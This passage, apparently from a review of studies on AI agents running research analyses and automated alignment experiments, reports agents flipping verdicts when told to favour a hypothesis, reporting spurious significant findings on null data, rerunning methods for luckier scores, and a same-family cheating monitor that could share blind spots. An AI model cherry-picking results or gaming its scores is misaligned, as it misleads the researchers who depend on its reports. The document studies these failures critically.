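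The two agents also had opposite defaults on whether to include two kinds of immigration measure together. The survey data came with both the stock (the share of foreign-born people in a country) and the flow (the recent change). Claude Code's main specification included both and reported an effect for each. Codex's main specification used one at a time because Codex judged the two measures too closely related to separate well. None of the 342 human specifications treated both as main variables, so the paper describes the joint approach as specific to Claude Code.

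Claude Code's habit was largely a different way of reporting a model that many human teams had also fitted. In 32 percent of the human specifications, the model included the other immigration measure as a control variable, and a regression with both measures gives the same coefficients whichever one the researcher calls the control. The habit still matters to a reader who compares headline results, because the effect of stock with flow held constant is a different quantity from the effect of stock alone.

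### When the estimates stay put and the verdict moves

Alizadeh and colleagues separate two layers of a study. The *design layer* consists of the choices about measures, samples, models and checks. The *verdict layer* is the step from the resulting estimates to a claim about the hypothesis. For instance, a researcher's rule might be to declare support if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Two executors could get the same six estimates and still reach opposite verdicts because they use different rules.

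To test the layers separately, the researchers repeated the 20 runs but also told each agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | Codex, default | Codex, told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a verdict of support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
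| Significantly negative estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts expressing support rose from 10 to 90 percent, while its estimates changed little. The rise from 18.7 to 26.0 percent was within the margin of error, though 20 runs were too few to rule out a real shift of that size. Codex's verdicts and estimates hardly changed.

The contrast arises partly because the study's percentages cover every specification that a run reported. They would stay the same if an agent fitted the same models as before but gave more prominence to the most favourable ones, which is the kind of selection the instruction asked for. Claude Code's change of verdict therefore mainly shows that it followed a bad instruction, and is weak evidence of what it would do when nobody asks for a particular answer. In the default runs, it found support only twice.

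The paper attributes the flip to missing decision rules. Claude Code wrote an explicit rule in 11 of its 20 default plans and in 8 of the 20 plans under the new instruction. Under that instruction, at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. But by the paper's own counts, having a rule did little to prevent the flip. Since 18 of the 20 runs declared support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 in the default condition. Codex also counts against this explanation, because its verdicts barely moved even though none of its default plans contained a rule.

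A larger change was that Claude Code's conclusions quoted the rule from the plan in only 2 runs, down from 10. In one run, the agent set aside its planned test, which gave a non-significant result, and instead counted how many estimates were negative. In another, it treated a p-value of 0.10 as good enough. Writing a rule in advance seems to help only if somebody checks that the agent applied it.

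Runs can vary widely in method and still share a habit of interpretation. Claude Code used many different specifications under both prompts, and its average estimates were similar, but its verdicts went from near-unanimous rejection under one prompt to near-unanimous support under the other. The 18 agreeing verdicts were not 18 independent judgements, because they had the same cause. A standard prompt in a laboratory's harness could have this effect on all of its studies, even if their methods sections looked different.

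Alignment studies leave similar room for judgment in the final verdict. In the experiment by Mytsyk and colleagues, sycophancy fell in the test with user pressure but not always in the test with the ordinary prompt. An AI system running the study could report this as success or as a mixed result, depending on which test it treats as decisive.

### A stated belief and a request for a compelling finding

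A stated belief could also bias an executor without any instruction to favour a result. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in another 20 runs per agent, telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore wanted tougher immigration laws. Each agent's mean estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007, slightly away from the stated belief. The number of runs that judged the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which chance could easily explain.

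The belief seemed to change some of the agents' methods. Claude Code tended to include more countries, while Codex more often adjusted for differences between countries and years. But none of the individual changes was statistically detectable. Across all the coded decisions, the two agents' changes had a correlation of −0.03, which could mean that models from different developers respond differently to the same prompt, or that the changes were mostly random.

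The paper contrasts this stability with human behaviour. The mean estimate was −0.013 among the 24 human teams least favourable to immigration and −0.001 among the 24 in the middle group. Given Auspurg and Brüderl's correction of the ideology study, this difference is weak evidence that political beliefs bias human estimates, so the agents may not differ from people here.

Other models may be easier to sway. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that assigned beliefs did move agents' estimates on the same immigration question. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reproduced that result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna.

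GPT-6-Luna nevertheless had a strong default on the same survey. Gunsilius and colleagues gave it a request from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted a briefing that led with the most compelling finding. In the original run, the agent fitted the same regression to six welfare outcomes. All six estimates were negative, and it chose support for the unemployed because its estimate was the clearest. Thirteen of 20 runs on the full data led with this analysis, as did 11 of 20 when the request came from the anti-immigration side.

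Selecting the clearest of several results makes an effect look stronger than it is, whichever political side benefits. To estimate this bias, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was statistically significant. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is weaker evidence but still statistically significant.

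The same habit was much more harmful when there was no effect to find. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything and asked the models for one compelling, defensible finding. GPT-6-Luna reported a statistically significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. Among newer and stronger models, the rate was 88 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. With a valid test and an analysis fixed in advance, it would be about 5 percent.

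Unlike the immigration survey, these simulations have a known right answer, and agents from two developers made errors in the same direction. In the averaging model, such errors would be part of the common bias, c. The request for a compelling finding pressured the agents, but many real requests contain similar pressure. The researchers did not give human analysts the same task, so people might do as badly.

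How far these results apply to alignment research is uncertain. Every executor in the immigration study started with the same finished survey data, and most of the variety came from how executors selected and modelled those data. In an alignment experiment, the executor usually produces the data too. An agent that tries fifty regressions on a survey might still pick the same judge model and the same sycophancy test every time.

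## 150 Claude agents analyse the same stock-market data

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) left more choices open than the immigration study did. They gave AI agents raw stock-market trading records and asked how the market had changed over ten years, so each agent had to choose its own measures.

The main experiment used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. The data had about 7 billion rows, covering every trade and every change in the best available prices from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each agent worked in a sealed software container, because agents in trial runs without containers had found and copied each other's results. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, including two later rounds of revision. As a check, 35 OpenAI Codex agents, running gpt-5.2-codex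 or gpt-5.3-codex, repeated the first round.

The design follows Menkveld and colleagues' *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about trading in European stock-index futures. Gao and Xiao's agents also tested six hypotheses, each stating that some property of the market had not changed. The two studies share only the hypothesis about market efficiency, so comparisons between the agents and the human teams are loose.

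For each hypothesis, each agent proposed a measure, estimated its average change per year and reported a standard error. The spread in the table is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the 150 estimates.

| Property | Meaning | Median change per year | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | How close price changes are to being unpredictable | −0.06% | 2.43 |
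| Quoted spread | Gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer | −6.21% | 0.43 |
| Realized spread | Profit per trade for whoever posted the price | +4.75% | 5.28 |
| Trading volume | Amount traded in a day | +5.84% | 10.69 |
| Volatility | Size of price swings within a day | +3.08% | 0.54 |
| Price impact | How far trades move the price | −10.31% | 10.34 |

An agent's own standard error was a poor indicator of how large these differences were. On four of the six hypotheses, the spread was more than three times the median agent's standard error, and as much as 15 times.

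Separate Opus 4.6 agents read each analyst agent's code to record its choices, and converted all the results to a common unit. A consistent mistake by Opus 4.6 would therefore affect every comparison in the study.

### Defaults that follow the model

In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information, so past price changes do not help anyone predict the next one. The agents measured this with autocorrelation and variance ratios. *Autocorrelation* is the correlation between successive price changes, which is zero if they are unpredictable. A *variance ratio* compares the variance of price changes over a long interval with the variance over a short one. If changes are unpredictable, their variance grows in proportion to the interval, so five-minute changes should have five times the variance of one-minute changes.

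Both measures are standard in finance, and the choice between them depended heavily on the model. Of the Sonnet agents, 87 percent chose autocorrelation. All 50 Opus agents chose variance ratios. Gao and Xiao's first report of the experiment, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), gives the figures for other forks:

| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency: autocorrelation | 87% | 0% |
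| Quoted spread: trend in the logarithm of the measure | 10% | 86% |
| Volatility: trend in the logarithm of the measure | 31% | 88% |
| Realized spread: equal weight for every trade | 79% | 18% |
| Trading volume: dollars instead of shares | 50% | 80% |

These are analytic defaults, and the two models' estimates differed significantly on all six hypotheses. But Gao and Xiao's breakdown of the variance does not support their conclusion that much of the disagreement among agents came from differences between the models. The choice of model accounted for 45 percent of the variance in the quoted-spread estimates, which were all close together anyway. It accounted for 13 percent on market efficiency and between 2 and 9 percent on realized spread, volume and price impact. Most of the variation on those four questions was between runs of the same model.

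A model can have a firm default for one analytic choice and still produce scattered estimates, because its other choices vary. Among the agents that chose autocorrelation, some tracked the correlation itself and others tracked its absolute value. One group's median estimate was +1.6 percent a year and the other's was −0.6 percent. These opposite signs may not reflect a disagreement about the market. If a correlation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, it rises while its absolute value falls, and both changes mean that prices have become less predictable.

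### One regression in all 150 runs

The two Claude models also shared a default on another analytic choice. All 150 agents estimated the yearly change by fitting a straight line over time to their measure or to its logarithm. In Menkveld and colleagues' study, only about 35 percent of the human teams did this, while another 58 percent averaged the percentage changes from each period to the next.

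The instructions may be part of the reason. Agents had to estimate an average change per year and test it against no change, and the sample answer in the instructions was a steady annual decline with its standard error. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that this framing favours a trend regression, although the instructions did not require one.

An experiment on the original futures data suggests that the wording is not the whole explanation. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the project materials that the human teams had received. All 158 runs used a trend regression for market efficiency, compared with 36 percent of the human teams. Unlike the human teams, the model wrote its code from a description without seeing the full dataset, because the data were confidential. Its prompt also added technical demands, such as processing the files month by month. Either difference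 could have made the model more likely to choose a simple regression.

The default also seems to have changed between versions. Huang and colleagues pooled 620 runs from GPT-5.2 and three earlier OpenAI models, 169 of which used relative changes for market efficiency. None of the GPT-5.2 runs did, so the earlier models must have used the method in about 37 percent of theirs. Researchers who switched from the older models to GPT-5.2 would have dropped a common method without deciding to.

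Averaging daily relative changes and scaling the result up to a year can give an estimate that is far too low, and this combination produced many of the extreme values among the human results. Huang and colleagues count its absence from the GPT-5.2 runs as an improvement. But they also found that no GPT-5.2 run removed or capped extreme observations, a precaution that about a third of the human teams took.

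It is less clear how far a default carries over from one study to another. In the futures experiment, GPT-5.2 chose variance ratios in 71 percent of runs. The Codex agents ran closely related OpenAI models, but on the SPY data 25 of them chose autocorrelation and only 9 chose variance ratios. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and data all differed. Still, it suggests that a default can depend on both the model and the task, in which case it would partly average out across a literature.

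### Whether trading volume rose or fell

Trading volume is the clearest case of a default that determines the answer. The agents had to determine whether "daily trading volume" had changed, but the instructions did not specify a unit. An agent could count the shares traded or add up their dollar value.

The two measures moved in opposite directions because SPY's price at least doubled over the period. Suppose 100 million shares trade at $200 on a day near the start, and 70 million trade at $400 on a day near the end. Share volume has fallen 30 percent, but dollar volume has risen 40 percent, from $20 billion to $28 billion.

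Among the Claude agents, the median estimate was about +6.1 percent a year for dollar volume and −4.6 percent for share volume. Agents that chose the same unit agreed almost exactly, with a spread of 0.25 points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. The choice of unit accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the estimates. All 150 estimates were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so a reader could not tell from the significance tests that another defensible analysis would reverse the result.

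| Executor | Chose dollar volume | Chose share volume |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (50 agents) | 40 | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (100 agents) | 50 | 50 |
| Codex (35 agents) | 1 | 34 |

The spread among the Codex agents was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. Claude's share-volume estimates were all close to −4.6 percent, so the Codex median was almost certainly negative, whereas the median of all the Claude estimates was +5.84 percent. The one Codex agent that measured in dollars found +5.8 percent, close to the Claude result for the same measure. The two developers' agents therefore disagreed about what to measure, but hardly disagreed about how to calculate it.

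If Opus had run every study of this question, about four in five papers would have reported growth. With Sonnet, the papers would have been evenly divided, and readers would soon have asked why. With Codex, nearly every paper would have reported a decline. The Codex literature would look the most reliable, although all three literatures would rest on the same data.

Share volume and dollar volume are both correct answers to a question about "volume" that doesn't specify the unit. Share volume shows how much of the fund changes hands, and dollar volume shows how much money moves through the market. The averaging model assumes a single true value, so it fits this case only once a reader has decided which quantity matters. The Codex studies would be accurate for a reader who wanted to know about shares, but would have a large error in common for one who wanted to know about money.

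Alignment research has the same difficulty with words such as "sycophancy". In Yang and colleagues' study, whether sycophancy rose or fell during training depended on the test.

### Two attempts to make the agents agree

Gao and Xiao then tried to bring the Claude agents' results closer together. In the first attempt, two AI reviewers, one running Sonnet and one running Opus, rated each report and criticised its methods, and the agent then revised its work. Forty-two percent of the agents changed a measure, and 44 percent moved an estimate by more than half a point. But the spread of estimates changed by less than 11 percent on every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28 percent of the estimates moved towards the group's median and 36 percent moved away from it.

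This is probably because each agent received different criticisms, so the revisions had no common direction. The agents went through a single round of review with simple prompts, and Gao and Xiao acknowledge that a better harness might do more.

The reviewers gave higher ratings to agents that measured trading volume in dollars, the more common choice. Gao and Xiao found a spread of only 0.82 points among the third of agents with the highest ratings, compared with 10.60 among the third with the lowest. Anyone who kept only the best-rated reports would have seen near-agreement, but largely because the reviewers had favoured one side of an open question.

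In the second attempt, every agent read the five reports with the highest average ratings and revised its work again. Within groups of agents that used the same measure, the spread usually fell by 80 to 99 percent. What happened to the results as a whole depended on whether the five reports agreed with one another:

- **Price impact.** Four of the five reports used one measure, which tracks how far the price moves after individual trades. Of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative, 58 switched to it, and the overall spread fell from 10.34 to 2.09 points.
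- **Trading volume.** Two reports used shares, two used dollars and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Another 17 agents began to count trades. The overall spread stayed at 10.69 points, although agents using the same unit now agreed to within a hundredth of a point.
- **Market efficiency.** Of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation, 62 switched to variance ratios. They applied the new measure inconsistently, some tracking its distance from the expected value and others the direction of the difference as well. The overall spread more than doubled, from 2.43 to 5.68 points.

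Gao and Xiao attribute most of this to imitation, and the volume results are good evidence for that. Large majorities of both groups switched to the measure the other group had started with. If the agents had compared the two measures and found one better, most of the switching should have been in one direction.

Gao and Xiao call the result a near-random reshuffle, but the agents changed their measures more often than random copying would predict. Two of the five reports used dollars and two used shares, so an agent that copied one of the five at random would have had a 40 percent chance of ending up with its original unit. About 60 of the 150 agents would then have done so, but only 14 did. The agents may have treated the request for a revised report as a request to change something. Gao and Xiao suggest sycophancy as the cause but did not test that explanation against others.

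The switching also changed the majority answer. Before the agents read the five reports, 90 of the 150 used dollar volume and found growth. Afterwards, 88 used share volume, which had declined. The data were the same throughout, and the five reports contained no argument that settled which unit the question referred to. If a laboratory's agents can read one another's best-rated reports, its results could converge or reverse in the same way.

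### When agreement between runs is informative

Agreement was much better evidence on the quoted spread. The instructions defined it as the difference between the best selling price and the best buying price, so the agents had little to interpret. The median estimate was −6.21 percent a year among the Claude agents and −6.17 among the Codex agents. These estimates match the raw data, in which the average quoted spread fell from about 0.49 hundredths of a percent of the price in 2015 to 0.28 in 2024, or roughly 6 percent a year.

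The Codex agents, by contrast, agreed on volume because nearly all of them resolved an ambiguous instruction the same way. A well-defined question could also have produced such a narrow spread of estimates, so the spread shows only that the model behaves consistently under one prompt and that chance has little effect on its estimates. To find out whether another defensible choice would reverse the answer, someone has to make that choice, either by using a different executor or by listing the forks in advance, as Gao and Xiao later did for published papers.

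Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret. The even split among the Sonnet agents exposed the ambiguity in "trading volume". Gao and Xiao propose running a group of agents before a human study begins, to find which parts of the question need a clearer definition. They also suggest that the variation among agents sets a lower limit on the variation to expect among human researchers, but they had no human results to test this on most of their hypotheses. The limit could be far too low to be useful, since all 150 agents fitted a trend line where most of the human teams had used another method.

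Such a check could easily miss a problem. In the Codex runs, one of the 35 agents found that volume had risen by 5.8 percent a year, and a researcher looking at the other 34 results could reasonably have dismissed that result as a mistake.

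## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The agents in the immigration and stock-market studies analysed existing data, but in two programmes at Anthropic, Claude agents carried out whole alignment experiments. They proposed ways to train a model, trained it and used the scores to decide what to try next. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make such research more correlated than human research.

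### One run, step by step

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that worked on ten alignment failures, in a separate run for each. For every failure, the researchers chose a small open model that exhibited it (the target model) and three to five public benchmarks that measure it. A run then had these steps:

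1. Four Claude agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, with a recipe for reproducing each one.
2. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents started work in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searched the web again and chose a training method.
3. The agent described its method in a short paper before it saw any result. AI monitors checked the code against the rules and against the paper.
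4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result and its code to a forum that all five could read.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. They produced 1,601 methods in all, from 44 for reward hacking to 216 for sycophancy. They were not allowed to train on benchmark data. They were also not allowed to train on text from Claude or any larger model, so an agent could not copy Claude's behaviour into the target.

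The score on each benchmark measures how much of the gap between the target's original result and a perfect result is closed by training. Raising a result from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap, for a score of 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

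| Failure | What the target model does wrong | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
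| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Deception | States something it holds to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
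| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |

The 26 percent for sycophancy is the geometric mean of results on three benchmarks, which differ widely. The best method closed 67.7 percent of the gap on a test of biased feedback and 33.3 percent on ELEPHANT, the personal-advice test, so the share on the third benchmark must have been below 10 percent. That benchmark tests whether a user's stated belief changes the model's factual answers, which is the closest of the three to the researchers' own definition of sycophancy.

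### Claude models in almost every role

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Literature reviewer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (four agents) |
| Researcher | Claude Opus 4.8 (five agents per failure) |
| Code monitor, before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Cheating monitor, after each run | Claude Sonnet 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing flagged cases |
| Auditor, inventing test conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge of those conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
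| Author of the categories for measuring diversity | Claude Opus 4.8 |

People chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate. The benchmarks' own scoring used a mix of fixed rules, specialised detectors and judge models. The five target models came from other developers, so a judge model's bias towards its own family's writing would matter less here than in a study of Claude's replies.

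The agent and the cheating monitor were both Opus 4.8, so they could share a blind spot. If the model treated some questionable step as normal practice, the agent might take that step and the monitor might approve it. The monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent), including 26 in which the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor evidently catches some misconduct by its own model family, but the count excludes anything that both the agent and the monitor missed, and the researchers did not try a monitor from another developer.

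### Gains on tests the agents never saw

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it in two further ways.

One test was Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds invented conversations with a model and an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The other test applied each method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the target, and the gains persisted.

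So the agents were doing more than fitting the benchmarks they were optimising. But some of the held-out benchmarks are less demanding than others. The one for power seeking consists of new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising, and the one for privacy is another section of one of the original benchmarks.

A side experiment also shows that a single held-out test can mislead. Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark to optimise. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4 percent on the held-out one. On two other prompt-injection tests, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, where the negative figure means that training made the model worse. This is why the main runs used several benchmarks.

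Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better audit results. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method on the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The researchers audited only four methods on each of these two failures, so they leave open whether the benefit of higher benchmark scores levels off.

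For comparison, 28 people proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. Each person had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the people could not see a score and revise their ideas, and because each agent result is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Anthropic's summary of the report draws a starker contrast on deception, stating that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent. But the 85 percent averages only the winning methods of several runs, whereas the 20 percent averages all six human ideas.

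In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

### Many methods of the same kind

The agents tried hundreds of methods but relied on very few ways of training a model. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used *self-distillation*, which here means training the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model to make the better response in a pair more likely. In seven of the ten failures, a single training method accounted for at least 88 percent of the proposals. In the other three, the most common accounted for 51 to 61 percent.

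This convergence differs from the trading-volume case, in which the agents' choice of unit decided the answer. Here a separate program measured every trained model, so a method's popularity did not raise its score. But the agents mostly tried variations on self-distillation, so the 216 sycophancy methods provide good evidence about that approach and almost none about preference optimisation. For the same reason, the fact that they closed at most 26 percent of the gap is only weak evidence that the problem is very hard. A side effect of self-distillation could also appear in nearly all of the methods.

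These categories are broad, and methods within one can differ a good deal. In the main sycophancy run, for instance, 74 percent of the methods also used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations as it generates text. The researchers therefore sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten finer families and tracked their *Shannon entropy*, a measure of variety. Entropy is zero if every method belongs to one family, one bit if the methods are split evenly between two families, and three bits if they are split evenly among eight.

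Averaged over the ten runs, variety stayed at about half its maximum and drifted down slightly. With eight families, that is 1.5 bits, or about the variety of three equally common families. In most runs the agents settled on one family partway through, but on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking they kept exploring to the end.

Chen and colleagues conclude that search breadth did not correlate with performance, since variety stayed nearly flat while the scores rose. This is weak evidence because they track the best score so far, which can never fall and so would have risen whatever happened to variety.

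### Giving each agent a different starting point

Anthropic's earlier programme, from April 2026, directly tested whether different starting points lead agents to take different approaches. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning published methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

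Each of those nine agents had received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Another team of nine worked without directions, and its agents soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directions prevented this, and the directed team also progressed faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without directions still reached almost three times the human score.

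In the August programme, different starting points had much less effect. Chen and colleagues ran three types of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each:

- **No human idea.** The agents chose their own direction.
- **One shared idea.** All five agents started from the same human proposal.
- **Five different ideas.** Each agent started from a different human proposal.

Teams with five ideas began with 1.9 bits of variety, compared with 1.5 bits for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits. The researchers calculated this figure over a moving window of eleven methods, and a window with ten methods from one family and one from another would have 0.44 bits. The final scores did not differ detectably either.

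Many differences between the two programmes could explain the contrast, including the problem, the version of Claude and the measure of variety. The instructions may also have mattered. The August agents had to try the human idea first but could abandon it for a better one, and they could all see which methods were leading. The April comparison is also less certain, because it involved only one team per condition. Different starting points evidently widen the early search, but they may not keep the agents' methods different once agents can copy the leading one.

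The April experiment also shows that a successful method can depend closely on the data used to develop it. The agents had developed their methods on chat data. When the researchers applied the best one to other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems gave no significant improvement. If many agents build on the same leading method, their work shares its dependence on the original dataset.

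### Why the agents converged

Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence mainly to the published literature. The pattern across failures supports this, because the dominant method for sycophancy differed from the one for power seeking. If the agents had simply favoured one training method, it would probably have dominated for every failure. The harness strengthened the literature's influence by giving all five agents the same survey. Claude had probably also learned about many of the same papers in training, so removing the survey would not entirely remove their influence.

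The forum and leaderboard are another likely cause, since their purpose was to let agents extend one another's code. The researchers reran the sycophancy experiment with parts of the harness missing:

| Version of the harness | Gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a ready-made survey | 29.4% |
| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |

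The scores suggest that sharing results and reading a survey both help. But each row is a single run, and the researchers found that scores from repeated runs of one version differed by more than the gaps between these rows. The experiment also doesn't show what causes convergence, because the report gives only the scores of these runs and not the variety of their methods. Grouping similar methods from the run without a forum would show whether agents still make the same choices when they cannot see one another's work.

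There is some evidence that Claude favors certain research directions by default. While developing the April harness, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, again including self-training. The agents had not yet tested these ideas, so the skew cannot have come from copying whichever scored best. It could reflect the model's preferences or the literature it learned from, which are hard to tell apart. The researchers describe this as a preliminary finding from their development logs.

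Another experiment forced the agents away from their usual choices. In two extra runs, an agent could train a method only if a Claude Sonnet 5 judge rated it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature.

| | Sycophancy, usual run | Sycophancy, novelty judge | Power seeking, usual run | Power seeking, novelty judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the winner | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
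| Gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The surprise ratings were high mostly because the filter admitted only methods that a Claude judge had rated above 60. The performance results are more informative, because they show that Claude could find unusual methods that did at least as well on the benchmarks as its usual ones. The audit results were mixed. On power seeking, the unusual method produced a much safer model than the usual one. On sycophancy, the unusual method did worse in the audit than the usual one and only slightly better than no training, despite its higher benchmark score. One run per failure is too few to tell whether novelty generally helps.

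The human ideas were about as conventional as the agents' usual winners, with surprise ratings of 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method had the same central technique of training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. If experienced people and Claude arrive at the same technique separately, the reason is more likely to be the literature or the technique's merits than a peculiarity of Claude.

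There is also direct evidence that the agents chose methods partly because they worked better. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched partway through from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, to preference optimisation, once the latter had begun to score better. Chen and colleagues also restricted the methods that agents could use on sycophancy. When they allowed only supervised fine-tuning, the best run closed 6.0 percent of the gap. When they also allowed a form of self-distillation, the best method closed 18.7 percent, and 84 percent of the methods that passed the capability tests used self-distillation. Without restrictions, the best method closed 26.4 percent of the gap. Self-distillation therefore clearly beat plain supervised fine-tuning on this target model, though the experiment did not compare it with preference optimisation.

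The rules of the harness narrowed the choices further. Since agents could not take training text from a larger model, 74 percent of the 1,601 methods used the target model's own output. Only two relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which the researchers attribute to the limit of 30 minutes on one GPU. Any executor would have faced these limits. The published literature and the merits of the leading techniques probably explain much of the remaining convergence. It is unknown how much is specific to Claude, because the researchers did not run the harness with agents based on another developer's model.

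### A capability rule that passed ten falls out of ten

The harness applied the same rule to every method, and that rule could leave a small loss of capability undetected in each study. Training a model to be safer can also make it less useful, so each trained model had to pass three capability tests. MMLU covers general knowledge, GSM8K covers school mathematics, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required format. The harness rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's interval.

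These intervals are wide because each score comes from only 200 IFEval prompts. Suppose the untrained model follows all the instructions in 70 percent of the prompts, which gives an interval of about 64 to 76 percent. If training lowers the score to 60 percent, the new interval is about 53 to 67 percent. The two intervals overlap, so the method passes despite a fall of ten points. Chen and colleagues calculate that the harness would reject a method only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

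Instruction-following scores fell in all ten studies. In the studies on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, they fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. All ten reported methods passed.

Each pass is defensible on its own, because chance could explain much of a single fall. Ten falls are much harder to explain by chance. If training had no effect on the scores, and rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that ten independent studies would all show a fall would be (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

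The studies were not fully independent, however. They used only five target models, and studies with the same target shared its baseline score. If the untrained Qwen model happened to score too high on the 200 prompts, all three studies that used it would tend to show a fall. Counting each target model once gives a probability of 1 in 32, but this still ignores that all five models answered the same prompts. The size of the falls adds to the evidence, though, since five of the ten were close to the limit.

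The overlap rule is also less sensitive than directly testing the difference between two scores. With 200 prompts per model and scores like those in the example, a standard test at the 5 percent level would detect a fall of about 9 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would usually be even more sensitive, because both answered the same questions. Some of the five largest falls might have been statistically significant individually under another common rule.

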